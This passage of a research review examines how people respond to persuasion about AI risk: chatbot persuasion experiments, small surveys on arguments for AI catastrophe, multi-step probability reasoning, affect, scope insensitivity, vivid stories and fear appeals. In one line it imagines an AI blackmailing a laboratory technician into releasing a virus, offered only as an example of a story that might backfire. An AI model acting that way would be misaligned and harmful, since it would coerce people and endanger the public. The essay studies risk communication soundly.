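Changed opinions don't necessarily produce action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which people were asked to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Having the AI concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a combination of all the strategies.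 Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among people who already had. Information may therefore be better for winning over the unconvinced than for getting supporters to act.

### When information works best

It seems obvious that a message should address a person's actual doubt. The isotope argument didn't do this for Wynne's farmers. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI always had the person's reasons for believing the theory, and a single message addressing those reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

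But the direct evidence for tailoring is weaker than this suggests. Costello and colleagues never tested a message that ignored the person's reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the person in advance, including the person's opinion and reasons for it, and this added less than half a point on average. A generic 200-word message had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation. Perhaps advance information adds little because people raise their own objections once they start talking. Political opinions may also depend less on particular pieces of evidence than conspiracy theories do, which would leave less for a tailored reply to correct.

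Explaining a mechanism should help when people hear experts disagree and can't tell whom to believe. Ranney and Clark argue that someone who understands the greenhouse effect can ask a sceptic how extra greenhouse gases could fail to warm the planet, instead of having to choose between two authorities. Other kinds of information can also work. Seven surprising statistics, with no explanation of the greenhouse effect, raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8 in another group of 38 Americans, at least as large a rise as the explanation had produced in a similar group.

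Explaining the mechanism of global warming and presenting statistics about it may work best together. Ranney and Clark gave 63 high school students 45 minutes of lessons on the mechanism, spread over a week. Some students also guessed six climate statistics and then learned the true figures, while the others did the same with unrelated statistics. After 34 days, the students given the climate statistics had retained about twice as much of what they learned about the mechanism.

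All these methods need people to pay attention, which is probably the hardest condition to meet outside an experiment. The political conversations lasted about nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments, and a median of 14 minutes in the later contest with human persuaders. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them seem to have found the discussion interesting. However, they had already set aside time for the survey, so the conversation didn't interrupt something else they were doing.

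Brief attention is sometimes enough. The conspiracy conversations worked at least as well when the AI wrote half as much, and the global warming text took two minutes. But a campaign still has to get people to start reading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person, so a campaign may achieve more by reaching more people than by improving its argument.

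## Experiments in which people read the case for AI catastrophe

To accept the case for AI catastrophe, people have to believe in something that has never happened, usually on the strength of an argument with several steps. Five small studies between 2016 and 2026 tested how people respond to this case. On average, participants became slightly more worried or thought catastrophe slightly more likely. But people who already took the risk seriously ran or helped to run all five studies, and only one included follow-up questions on a later day.

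### Four essays and a placebo

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers of his site, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and say how concerned they were about AI. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous: a long explainer from the website Wait But Why, a list of questions and answers by Alexander, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth was a placebo, in which the physicist Sean Carroll discussed whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs.

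In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale. People who read an AI essay ended up more concerned than the placebo group, by more than chance would easily explain, but no AI essay was clearly more effective than the others. Cantor estimated that his essay was about a fifth as long as the rest, and it did only slightly worse. Length also mattered little in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

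A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. However, only 2,347 of the 3,627 participants answered the second survey. If concern faded more among those who dropped out, the true figure is lower.

Alexander worried about demand effects, so he questioned only half the participants before they read anything. The other half, who had no earlier answer to raise, gave similar results. One commenter on the post thought this missed the problem, because readers who like a writer may agree more readily when he is obviously trying to convince them. The commenter wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. The placebo, Carroll's essay, only partly answers this objection, because some of its readers wrote to ask what it had to do with AI risk and so presumably felt less pressure to sound worried.

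The participants were also unusual. They were fans of one blog, only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60% said they knew it fairly well. They also took part six years before ChatGPT. For both reasons, the result is a poor guide to how the public would react in 2026.

Another commenter searched the published data for people who believed the argument but didn't worry. Four participants gave the highest possible ratings to human-level AI arriving within a century, turning hostile and defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. A third commenter suggested that these four might expect clever people to solve the problem first, since one question asked what would happen if nobody made a particular effort to prevent it. Four people is a very small number, but their answers show that a person can accept every part of the case without becoming concerned.

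### News stories, before and after

Alexia Georgiadis ran the next test for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. Its *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger and gave a new estimate. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

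This is a large change for a single news item, but the study had no control group, and demand effects could explain some of it. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted.

She also asked people to list and rank events that could cause human extinction. She counted moving AI up the list or adding it as greater awareness, and moving it down as no effect. An average of 40% of participants met the test for greater awareness. A commenter rightly objected to this method. People who answer carelessly will move AI up about as often as they move it down, so counting only upward moves will show greater awareness even if the video did nothing. The average probability estimate doesn't have this flaw, because it includes people who lowered theirs.

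Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. It's hard to say why, because each item had only 50 participants and the items differed in many ways. One commenter thought a CNN video had done well because it featured the physicist Stephen Hawking. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with a documentary maker, and that an article mainly about Hawking hadn't done especially well.

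### Short arguments, with and without objections

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts tested short summaries of ten arguments for AI risk, plus a control text. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or something close to it, read one text, and estimated it again.

AI Impacts reported that in the main round of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise after a real argument was 1.3 percentage points. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap as large as 100 to 75 would still appear about one time in fifteen, so these figures are only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

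Grace and Young introduced the control text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, and it did better than two of the ten at raising estimates of the risk. Perhaps people took "compelling" to mean "true", since it's much easier to agree that AI will make a lot of music than that it will end civilisation. If so, campaigners who test messages by asking people how compelling they are may end up choosing the least controversial one.

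The most successful arguments were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people using AI to make very destructive tools or events moving too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI as a new and dangerous kind of agent came next, and the argument from expert opinion was the least successful. Only about 45 people read each text in the main round, so the exact order could easily change in another sample.

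In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. A split of 21 to 7 would happen by chance about one time in 80. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose on average in the second and fourth rounds. They concluded that the counterarguments had probably lowered the estimates in the first round. This seems likely, but they didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the people in the first round may have differed in some other way.

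The counterarguments came last, without replies. Readers who can't judge a technical dispute may reasonably assume that the last point stands if nobody has replied to it. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel out the effect of merely seeing an objection. Campaigners can't solve the problem by leaving objections out, because people will hear them elsewhere, probably without the replies.

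### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Around the beginning of 2025, Noah Wilson ran a pilot study that seems much more encouraging. He randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes to read. 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. In *Effective AI Outreach*, his post on the study, he took this as evidence that brief explanations can effectively raise concern.

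Wilson gave everyone a text about AI risk, with no control group, and then asked how reading it had affected them. He didn't measure their concern beforehand. Twenty of the readers were friends and family who had heard him talk about AI risk for months. The other 80 were paid strangers, but they could also see what he hoped to find.

Asking people whether a text changed their views is a poor substitute for comparing their answers before and after reading it. About four-fifths of Wilson's readers said a short text had made them more concerned, but in the AI Impacts poll only 20% raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe after reading one. Concern and probability are different measures, but so large a gap would still be surprising if all those readers of Wilson's had become more worried. Many of them probably meant that they agreed with the text or thought the subject was serious.

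Ratings of how far an argument changed people's minds can be hard to interpret when some of them already agreed with it. The makers of a chatbot that argues for taking extinction risk seriously ask users for such a rating, up to "completely changed my mind". In the discussion under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one of the makers wrote that some AI safety researchers had given positive ratings, though they had presumably agreed with the chatbot from the start. Other people gave it 0 out of 10 because they were already convinced.

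Wilson also misread the medium effect size he reported for concern. He treated it as the effect of reading, but it measures how much the four texts differed from one another. If all four had raised concern by the same large amount, it would have been zero. A story about humans gradually losing control had the highest score, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

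### An evening at Harvard

A March 2026 survey by Kestin and Soares compared people's answers before and after a book event. Their average estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
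|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern makes sense because newcomers have more to learn from a talk. Alexander's 2016 data show a hint of it too. Concern rose by 0.8 points among participants who knew only a little about AI risk, compared with 0.5 points overall. He thought the difference might be chance, but the overall average includes those newcomers, who were 38% of participants, so concern must have risen by only about 0.3 points among the rest.

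But respondents to the Harvard survey reported their prior familiarity only after the event. They might well have judged how much they had known beforehand by how new the arguments seemed. That would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

The 12-point rise among the Harvard newcomers is also a poor guide to newcomers in general. Most of the Americans in the AI Impacts poll had probably read little about AI risk, and their estimates rose by 1.3 points after they read one short text. The Harvard newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they heard about an hour of talk and discussion.

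Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 16% on average, about a third of the audience's average. This self-selection could bias the result in either direction, because sympathetic people may be easier to persuade, but someone who starts at 90% can't raise their estimate much. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

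Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. That is a good reason to think the shift wasn't luck. But the study had no control group, so the ratio doesn't establish that the arguments caused the shift, because social pressure could have produced the same result.

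Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book it promoted, and co-wrote the paper measuring the talk's effect. Kestin, the paper's other author, moderated the discussion. The polling was anonymous, the questions are public, and Kestin and Soares are frank about their sample. Their involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, but it matters for the interpretation. For example, people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. But people also become more confident when a good speaker sways them, and an independent researcher might have given more weight to that possibility.

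In a conversation of about 35 minutes, Kestin drew out Soares's arguments and raised objections, such as whether AI systems trained on human writing might be easier to align with human values. The audience's estimates still rose. They heard Soares respond, whereas the first AI Impacts participants saw objections with no reply. This fits the idea that objections weaken a case most when nobody answers them, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

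### How convincing steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion

A long argument can be convincing at every step and still leave people doubting its conclusion. Suppose Imran reads an essay with five steps:

1. Companies will build AI that is far more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems will pursue long-term goals.
3. Those goals will conflict with what people need to survive.
4. Nobody will notice and fix the problem in time.
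5. The AI will win the resulting conflict.

Imran thinks the first step is 80% likely to be true, and he gives each later step an 80% chance if all the steps before it are true. The chance that all five steps are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Although he found every step convincing, he can consistently think the conclusion is probably false.

Small differences in confidence in each step have a large effect on the total. If Imran had given each step 90%, the total would be 59%, and if he had given each step 70%, it would be 17%. Even an essay that removed all his doubt about one step would raise his total only from 33% to 41%.

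The multiplication is valid only because each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true. If Imran had given each step 80% without assuming the earlier ones, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be close to 80% if one doubt lay behind all his answers. For instance, he might think there's a 20% chance that AI progress stalls, but be almost sure of everything else if it doesn't.

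The number of steps in a published case for catastrophe depends on who counts them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the argument by Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky as depending on three open questions. A reader who gave each answer the argument needs an 80% chance would, after multiplying the three, give the whole argument a 51% chance. If the reader gave each answer a 50% chance, the result would be about 13%.

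People who accept the danger can reply that it may not depend on every step of the argument. Alexander's participants were most doubtful that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 and that it would become superintelligent within a year of arriving. He pointed out that the argument doesn't strictly depend on either claim. AI that arrives in 2120, or takes 30 years to become much more capable than people, could still be dangerous.

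There may also be several routes to catastrophe. Suppose Imran thinks there is also a 10% chance that people will deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, independently of his five steps. His total is then 1 − (0.67 × 0.9), or about 40%. A campaigner can make catastrophe seem more likely by listing many routes, while a sceptic can make it seem less likely by dividing each route into many steps. Neither list is very useful unless its author has thought carefully about each item and how the items depend on one another.

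It isn't clear that people reason like this when they read. If they did, an essay that focused on one step should mostly have raised belief in that step. Alexander looked for this pattern and didn't find it, although his data were noisy. He suggested that people who became more worried about AI in general may have raised all their answers. No study has yet compared a short chain of steps with a long one. Focus groups give a little indirect support to the idea that doubtful steps matter. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants found catastrophe more plausible after hearing about a real incident, perhaps because it showed them that one doubtful step had already happened.

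The arithmetic can explain why people think catastrophe is unlikely, but it can't explain why they don't worry about it. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so Imran needs some other reason to stay calm about a 33% chance of human extinction.

### Size, direction and durability

The three studies that compared probability estimates before and after people encountered the arguments found average rises of 1.3, 6.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The smallest rise was in the AI Impacts poll, the only one of the three studies with a control text. Demand effects may explain part of the difference, but so may the amount people read, watched or heard, because the AI Impacts texts were also the shortest. In both the AI Impacts poll and the Harvard survey, more than 60% of people gave the same answer before and after.

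Average estimates or concern rose in every study, except when people read counterarguments with no reply. Warnings about extinction therefore don't seem to backfire for the average reader, though a minority may still react badly. In 2016, several commenters on Alexander's post complained about the essay they had read. One woman stopped reading Cantor's essay when it wrongly described what she was thinking.

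There is very little evidence about how long the effect lasts. About two-thirds of the effect on Alexander's readers remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o about politics. But his readers were already interested in AI risk and may have kept reading about it. Nobody has published a follow-up of several months for any of the five studies.

Almost all of this evidence is about how likely people think a catastrophe is. Only Alexander compared the concern of people who had read the case with that of people who hadn't, using readers of his own blog in 2016.

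Most of the larger recent trials did not test whether reading the case for AI catastrophe changes people's concern. Neuroscience News described experiments with 10,800 people on whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 people to one of several arguments about AI's harms to see which would make them willing to act, and the extinction argument came last, according to ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*. A message can increase worry without making anyone willing to act, so this result doesn't show whether the extinction argument changed concern.

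A randomised test of the public's concern, with a follow-up months later, would be easy to run. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 people in each of two groups, or about 600 at the start if a third dropped out before the follow-up, as they did in Alexander's study. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each. At that price, the first survey would cost about $1,900 for a text that takes three minutes to read.

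## Feelings, vivid stories and large numbers

Imran's estimate of a 33% chance of human extinction did not frighten him. Psychologists who study risk have long argued that worry depends heavily on the images and feelings a danger brings to mind, which a probability may not change. Most of their best-known experiments were about subjects like nuclear power and charity appeals rather than AI, and other researchers could not reproduce some of the results.

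### Judging a technology by how it feels

The affect heuristic is judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. For example, someone hears "nuclear power", pictures Chernobyl, and has an unpleasant feeling. If asked how risky nuclear power is, she can rely on that feeling instead of accident statistics and answer "very". If then asked how beneficial it is, she can rely on the same feeling and answer "not very".

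This would explain why, in surveys, the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is. The pattern is odd because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so one might expect the risky technologies that remain to be fairly useful on average. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to see whether feelings could be responsible, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

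In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. About half of them had only five seconds for each answer. If people use feelings as a shortcut, hurrying them should strengthen the inverse link between risk and benefit. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few students it could easily be due to chance.

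In the second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each paragraph covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although they had read nothing new about benefits. Individual students often did not follow this pattern. The paragraphs moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time, and in 45% of those cases the other rating also moved as predicted.

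Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British adults. The main result held, with one exception.

| What people read | Rating the text didn't address | Predicted change | Average change, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
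| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Neither version of the experiment measured whether the paragraphs changed people's feelings, so neither can show that feelings linked the two ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Or they may infer one from the other. Someone who learns that an industry has a good safety record might conclude that competent people run it, and so expect it to be good at producing electricity too.

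Suppose Priya, a primary school teacher, plans her lessons with a chatbot that saves her an hour a day and is always polite. When a pollster asks her about the risks of AI, she thinks of her chatbot, which she likes, and says the risks are low. Every good lesson plan may make AI seem a little safer to her. The replication suggests that campaigners would not alarm Priya by arguing that chatbots are less useful than she thinks, because information about low benefits did not make people see more risk.

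However, no experiment has shown that pleasant chatbots make people less worried about extinction. Priya may also feel differently about her chatbot than about "superintelligence", which might remind her of a film. Her answer to a poll could then depend on which one the question brings to mind.

### Dread and the unknown

Researchers have also studied which features of a hazard make people think it risky. From the 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on features such as how new, how deadly and how easy to control they were. This work is known as the psychometric study of risk. In a 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, Slovic described two dimensions that capture most of the differences between hazards.

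The first dimension is dread. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many people at once, and the thought of it horrifies them. The second is how unknown the hazard is. A hazard scores high on this if it is new, hard to observe, slow to do harm, or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored low. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

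On this account, an AI catastrophe should terrify people, since campaigners describe it as new, deadly, global and impossible to control. A chatbot is almost the opposite, because people choose to use it, know it well and can close the window. Both are called "AI", so a person's answer to a question about AI may reflect either one or a mixture.

People can also agree that a hazard has dreadful features without dreading it. Imran would probably agree that human extinction is deadly and uncontrollable, and he could agree that it has every other feature on Slovic's list, without feeling any dread. The psychometric studies mostly used hazards that people already had some picture of, so they don't explain how anyone comes to dread a danger they know only from an argument.

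### When feelings and estimates come apart

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that people both judge a risk and feel something about it. The judgment and the feeling often conflict, and when they do, people often act on the feeling. Someone who is afraid of flying may believe that it is safer than driving and still take the car.

The risk-as-feelings account differs from the affect heuristic, in which feelings shape judgment. Denise, the garden centre manager, tripled her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe without becoming more worried. If her estimate had simply followed her feelings, it should not have changed. The risk-as-feelings account allows for this because it holds that feelings depend on how vividly a person can picture an outcome and how soon they expect it, and much less on its exact probability.

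An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, also from 2001, shows how little probability can matter. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, people would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%. The mere possibility of a shock seems to have produced most of the fear.

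If people respond to AI catastrophe in the same way, raising someone's estimate from 5% to 15% may do very little to their worry. People who find the thought frightening may already be frightened at 5%, and people who can't picture it may still be calm at 15%. This is only a guess, because a hypothetical shock is very different from the end of humanity, but it would help explain Denise's answers.

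### Why eight billion deaths may not feel much worse than a million

Slovic (2007) argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that each additional death adds less to people's feelings than the one before. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One simple model is v(n) = n^0.5, where n is the number of deaths and v(n) is how bad they feel.

| Deaths, n | How bad, if every life counts equally | How bad it feels, if v(n) = n^0.5 |
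|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | about 89,000 |

The function is concave, so it keeps rising but less and less steeply. The first death adds 1 to the total, and the 88th adds about 0.05. The death of everyone on Earth feels about 89,000 times as bad as one death, though it would be 8 billion times as bad if every life counted equally.

The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. Slovic takes it from some studies of brightness, in which a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. Nobody has measured the exponent for human extinction, and the result depends heavily on it. Eight billion deaths would feel about 10 times as bad as one with an exponent of 0.1, and about 800 million times as bad with an exponent of 0.9.

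*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care more about the proportion of lives saved than the number. They also saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than from a camp of 250,000.

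These results have proved less reliable than those of the affect experiments. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people. Both repeats of one study found the same insensitivity as the original. All three repeats of the other found the reverse, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of a larger group. So no single curve describes how people value lives, and how researchers ask the question can reverse the result.

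Even if the concave curve is right, it can't explain indifference to extinction. The curve never falls, so eight billion deaths should feel worse than a hundred. If proportions matter most, extinction should feel as bad as possible, because it kills 100% of people. Slovic accepts that the curve doesn't explain why people ignore genocide, and proposes a second one in which compassion collapses as numbers grow. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write this as R = X × N^(−b), where R is the response, X is the response to a single victim, N is the number of victims and b is between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, the response to 100 victims is a tenth of the response to one.

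Slovic's evidence for this includes an Israeli experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, in which people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight, although the total cost was the same. But when people had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People can apparently take numbers into account when they have something to compare them with.

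A more basic problem with applying these findings to extinction is that the experiments asked people about helping strangers, while an AI catastrophe would also kill the person reading about it, along with their children and friends. People can certainly feel the deaths of a few people they love even if they can't feel the deaths of eight billion, so numbness to large numbers can be only part of the reason they stay calm.

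### One named child

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to people who appear only as statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people who had just taken part in another study the chance to donate up to $5 of their earnings. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read that millions of people in several African countries were short of food. Those who read about Rokia gave far more. A third group read about Rokia together with the statistics and gave $1.43 on average, not reliably more than the $1.14 given by those who read the statistics alone.

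This experiment became famous, and charities and campaigners still rely on the idea. But FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness* and marks it as failed. Maier and colleagues (2024) found that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the differences in donations, with a margin of error that reached only 0.3%. Their participants said what they would give instead of donating real money, which might matter, but a strong effect should still have produced some measurable difference.

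Other studies also found that focusing on a single victim has little or no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results, allowing for journals' tendency to publish striking findings, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports that appeals about one victim were no more effective than appeals about many, including at increasing support for policies.

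Vivid stories may affect feelings more reliably than donations. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of a sick child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child with cancer produced more emotion than a description of the hospital's work, yet made people less willing to give. Campaigners therefore can't assume that an audience moved by a story will act on it.

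### Stories about victims of AI

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with Alexander Saeri and other colleagues. The researchers wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

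Concern rose after every story. Since everyone read about AI, part of this rise could be a demand effect, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy, because both groups could guess equally well what the researchers hoped to find. Readers of the individual stories ended up more concerned, but only by 0.06 points on the concern scale. If the versions worked equally well, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but so small that a campaigner would be unlikely to notice it.

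Ward and colleagues also asked participants how vivid the stories were and how controllable the risks seemed. Participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, though one caption in the write-up has this reversed. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. They attributed about 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference between versions to vividness and almost none to control, and concluded that vividness fully accounted for the difference.

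Mediation analysis multiplies two numbers. In an invented example, the individual version raises vividness by 0.5 points, and among people who read the same version, each extra point of vividness goes with 0.08 points more concern. The estimated effect through vividness is then 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 points. The first number can come from an experiment, because researchers can decide which version people read. The second is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation, since researchers can't control how vivid each person finds the text.

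That correlation could have several causes. Some people have strong imaginations and worry easily, so they rate any story as vivid and any risk as serious. Others may call a story vivid because it worried them. A story about one victim may also explain more clearly how the harm happens, and readers who understood it better might find it both more vivid and more worrying. In each case the analysis would overstate the effect of vividness. The claim that vividness explains the whole effect is even weaker. The estimate for all other routes combined was 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so those routes could account for the entire difference.

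*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (2016) similarly concluded that, in charity, identifying a victim works by helping people picture the victim and so feel sympathy. This conclusion also rests on mediation analysis and has the same weakness. A better test would keep the victim the same and change only how vividly the story describes what happens. If concern still rose, vividness would be the likely reason.

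### What a vivid story about the future can do

Extinction has no victims yet, but most of the stories in Ward's experiment came from news reports about people who had already been harmed. The exception was a story about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, which participants found the most compelling of all. So a story can hold people's attention even if its events haven't happened. But nerve agents are a familiar horror, and one successful story isn't enough to show that fiction about misaligned AI would do as well.

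In a comment on LessWrong, an online forum that carried a copy of the post, one reader doubted that the result would apply to extinction and thought that very specific stories about it could backfire. The commenter gave no evidence, but there is good reason to take the worry seriously. Suppose Denise's nephew replaces his essay with a story in which an AI blackmails a laboratory technician in Lyon into releasing a virus. Denise can now picture the danger, which she couldn't before. But these exact events are far less likely than an AI catastrophe in general. If she thinks the technician would just go to the police, she may conclude that the whole argument is flawed. The nephew could reduce this risk by telling her that the story is one of many ways things could go wrong, though that would make it less dramatic.

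A vivid story doesn't have to be about one person. Some theorists worry that stories about individuals make readers look for individual solutions to problems that need political ones. *There's More to the Story* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett, 2020) found that stories about individuals and whole communities could both increase support for action by the community. A story about a town that loses control of its power grid might therefore work as well as one about a single engineer.

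An invented story can explain a mechanism and give people an image to attach a feeling to, but it cannot show that the event is likely. Real incidents can also serve as evidence, and they make similar events easier to recall, which affects how likely people think those events are. Fear causes problems if people see nothing they can do about the danger. A vivid story can raise concern even if it is inaccurate. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that vividness can go too far, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done this for nuclear power.

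## Fear, hope and the belief that something can be done

If a story about AI frightens Denise, she could write to a politician or try not to think about it again. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades through fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. Many think frightened people act only if they believe acting will help.

### Two judgements about a threat

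The best-known version of this idea is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains that people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they give the message no more thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. Witte divides efficacy, the belief that they can, into two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it.

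Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably use it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who is just as afraid but thinks it's too late to prevent the cancer can only try to reduce the fear, which Witte calls fear control. They might refuse to think about cancer, decide that doctors exaggerate, or get angry with whoever gave the warning.

The model predicts that people switch from danger control to fear control when the threat starts to seem greater than their ability to deal with it. Suppose that, on an invented scale used for both, Denise rates her ability to do something about AI at 4 and the threat at 2. A message that raises her threat rating to 3 should make her more willing to act, but one that raises it to 6 should make her give up.

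Witte illustrates the need for efficacy with an opinion poll from France after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were assuring people that their own reactors were safe. Among people living near two French nuclear sites, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. But efficacy does not move people who see no threat. In 1988 American officials urged most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes and cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not think radon endangered them.

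Imran may be calm about a 33% chance of extinction because he feels helpless and is suppressing his fear, or because he never felt that the danger applied to him. The model can explain almost any failed warning in one of these two ways, so researchers can test it only if they measure threat, fear and efficacy separately.

Witte's model also fits personal health better than politics. Sunscreen protects the person who uses it, whatever other people do. Denise could easily write to a politician, but she may doubt that one letter would make a difference, or that compulsory safety tests would prevent a catastrophe. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as fear control, but if the protests make the reactor safer, the protesters have controlled the danger. For a risk that only governments and companies can reduce, protest may be one of the few useful things an ordinary person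 can do.

### Whether frightening messages work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended.

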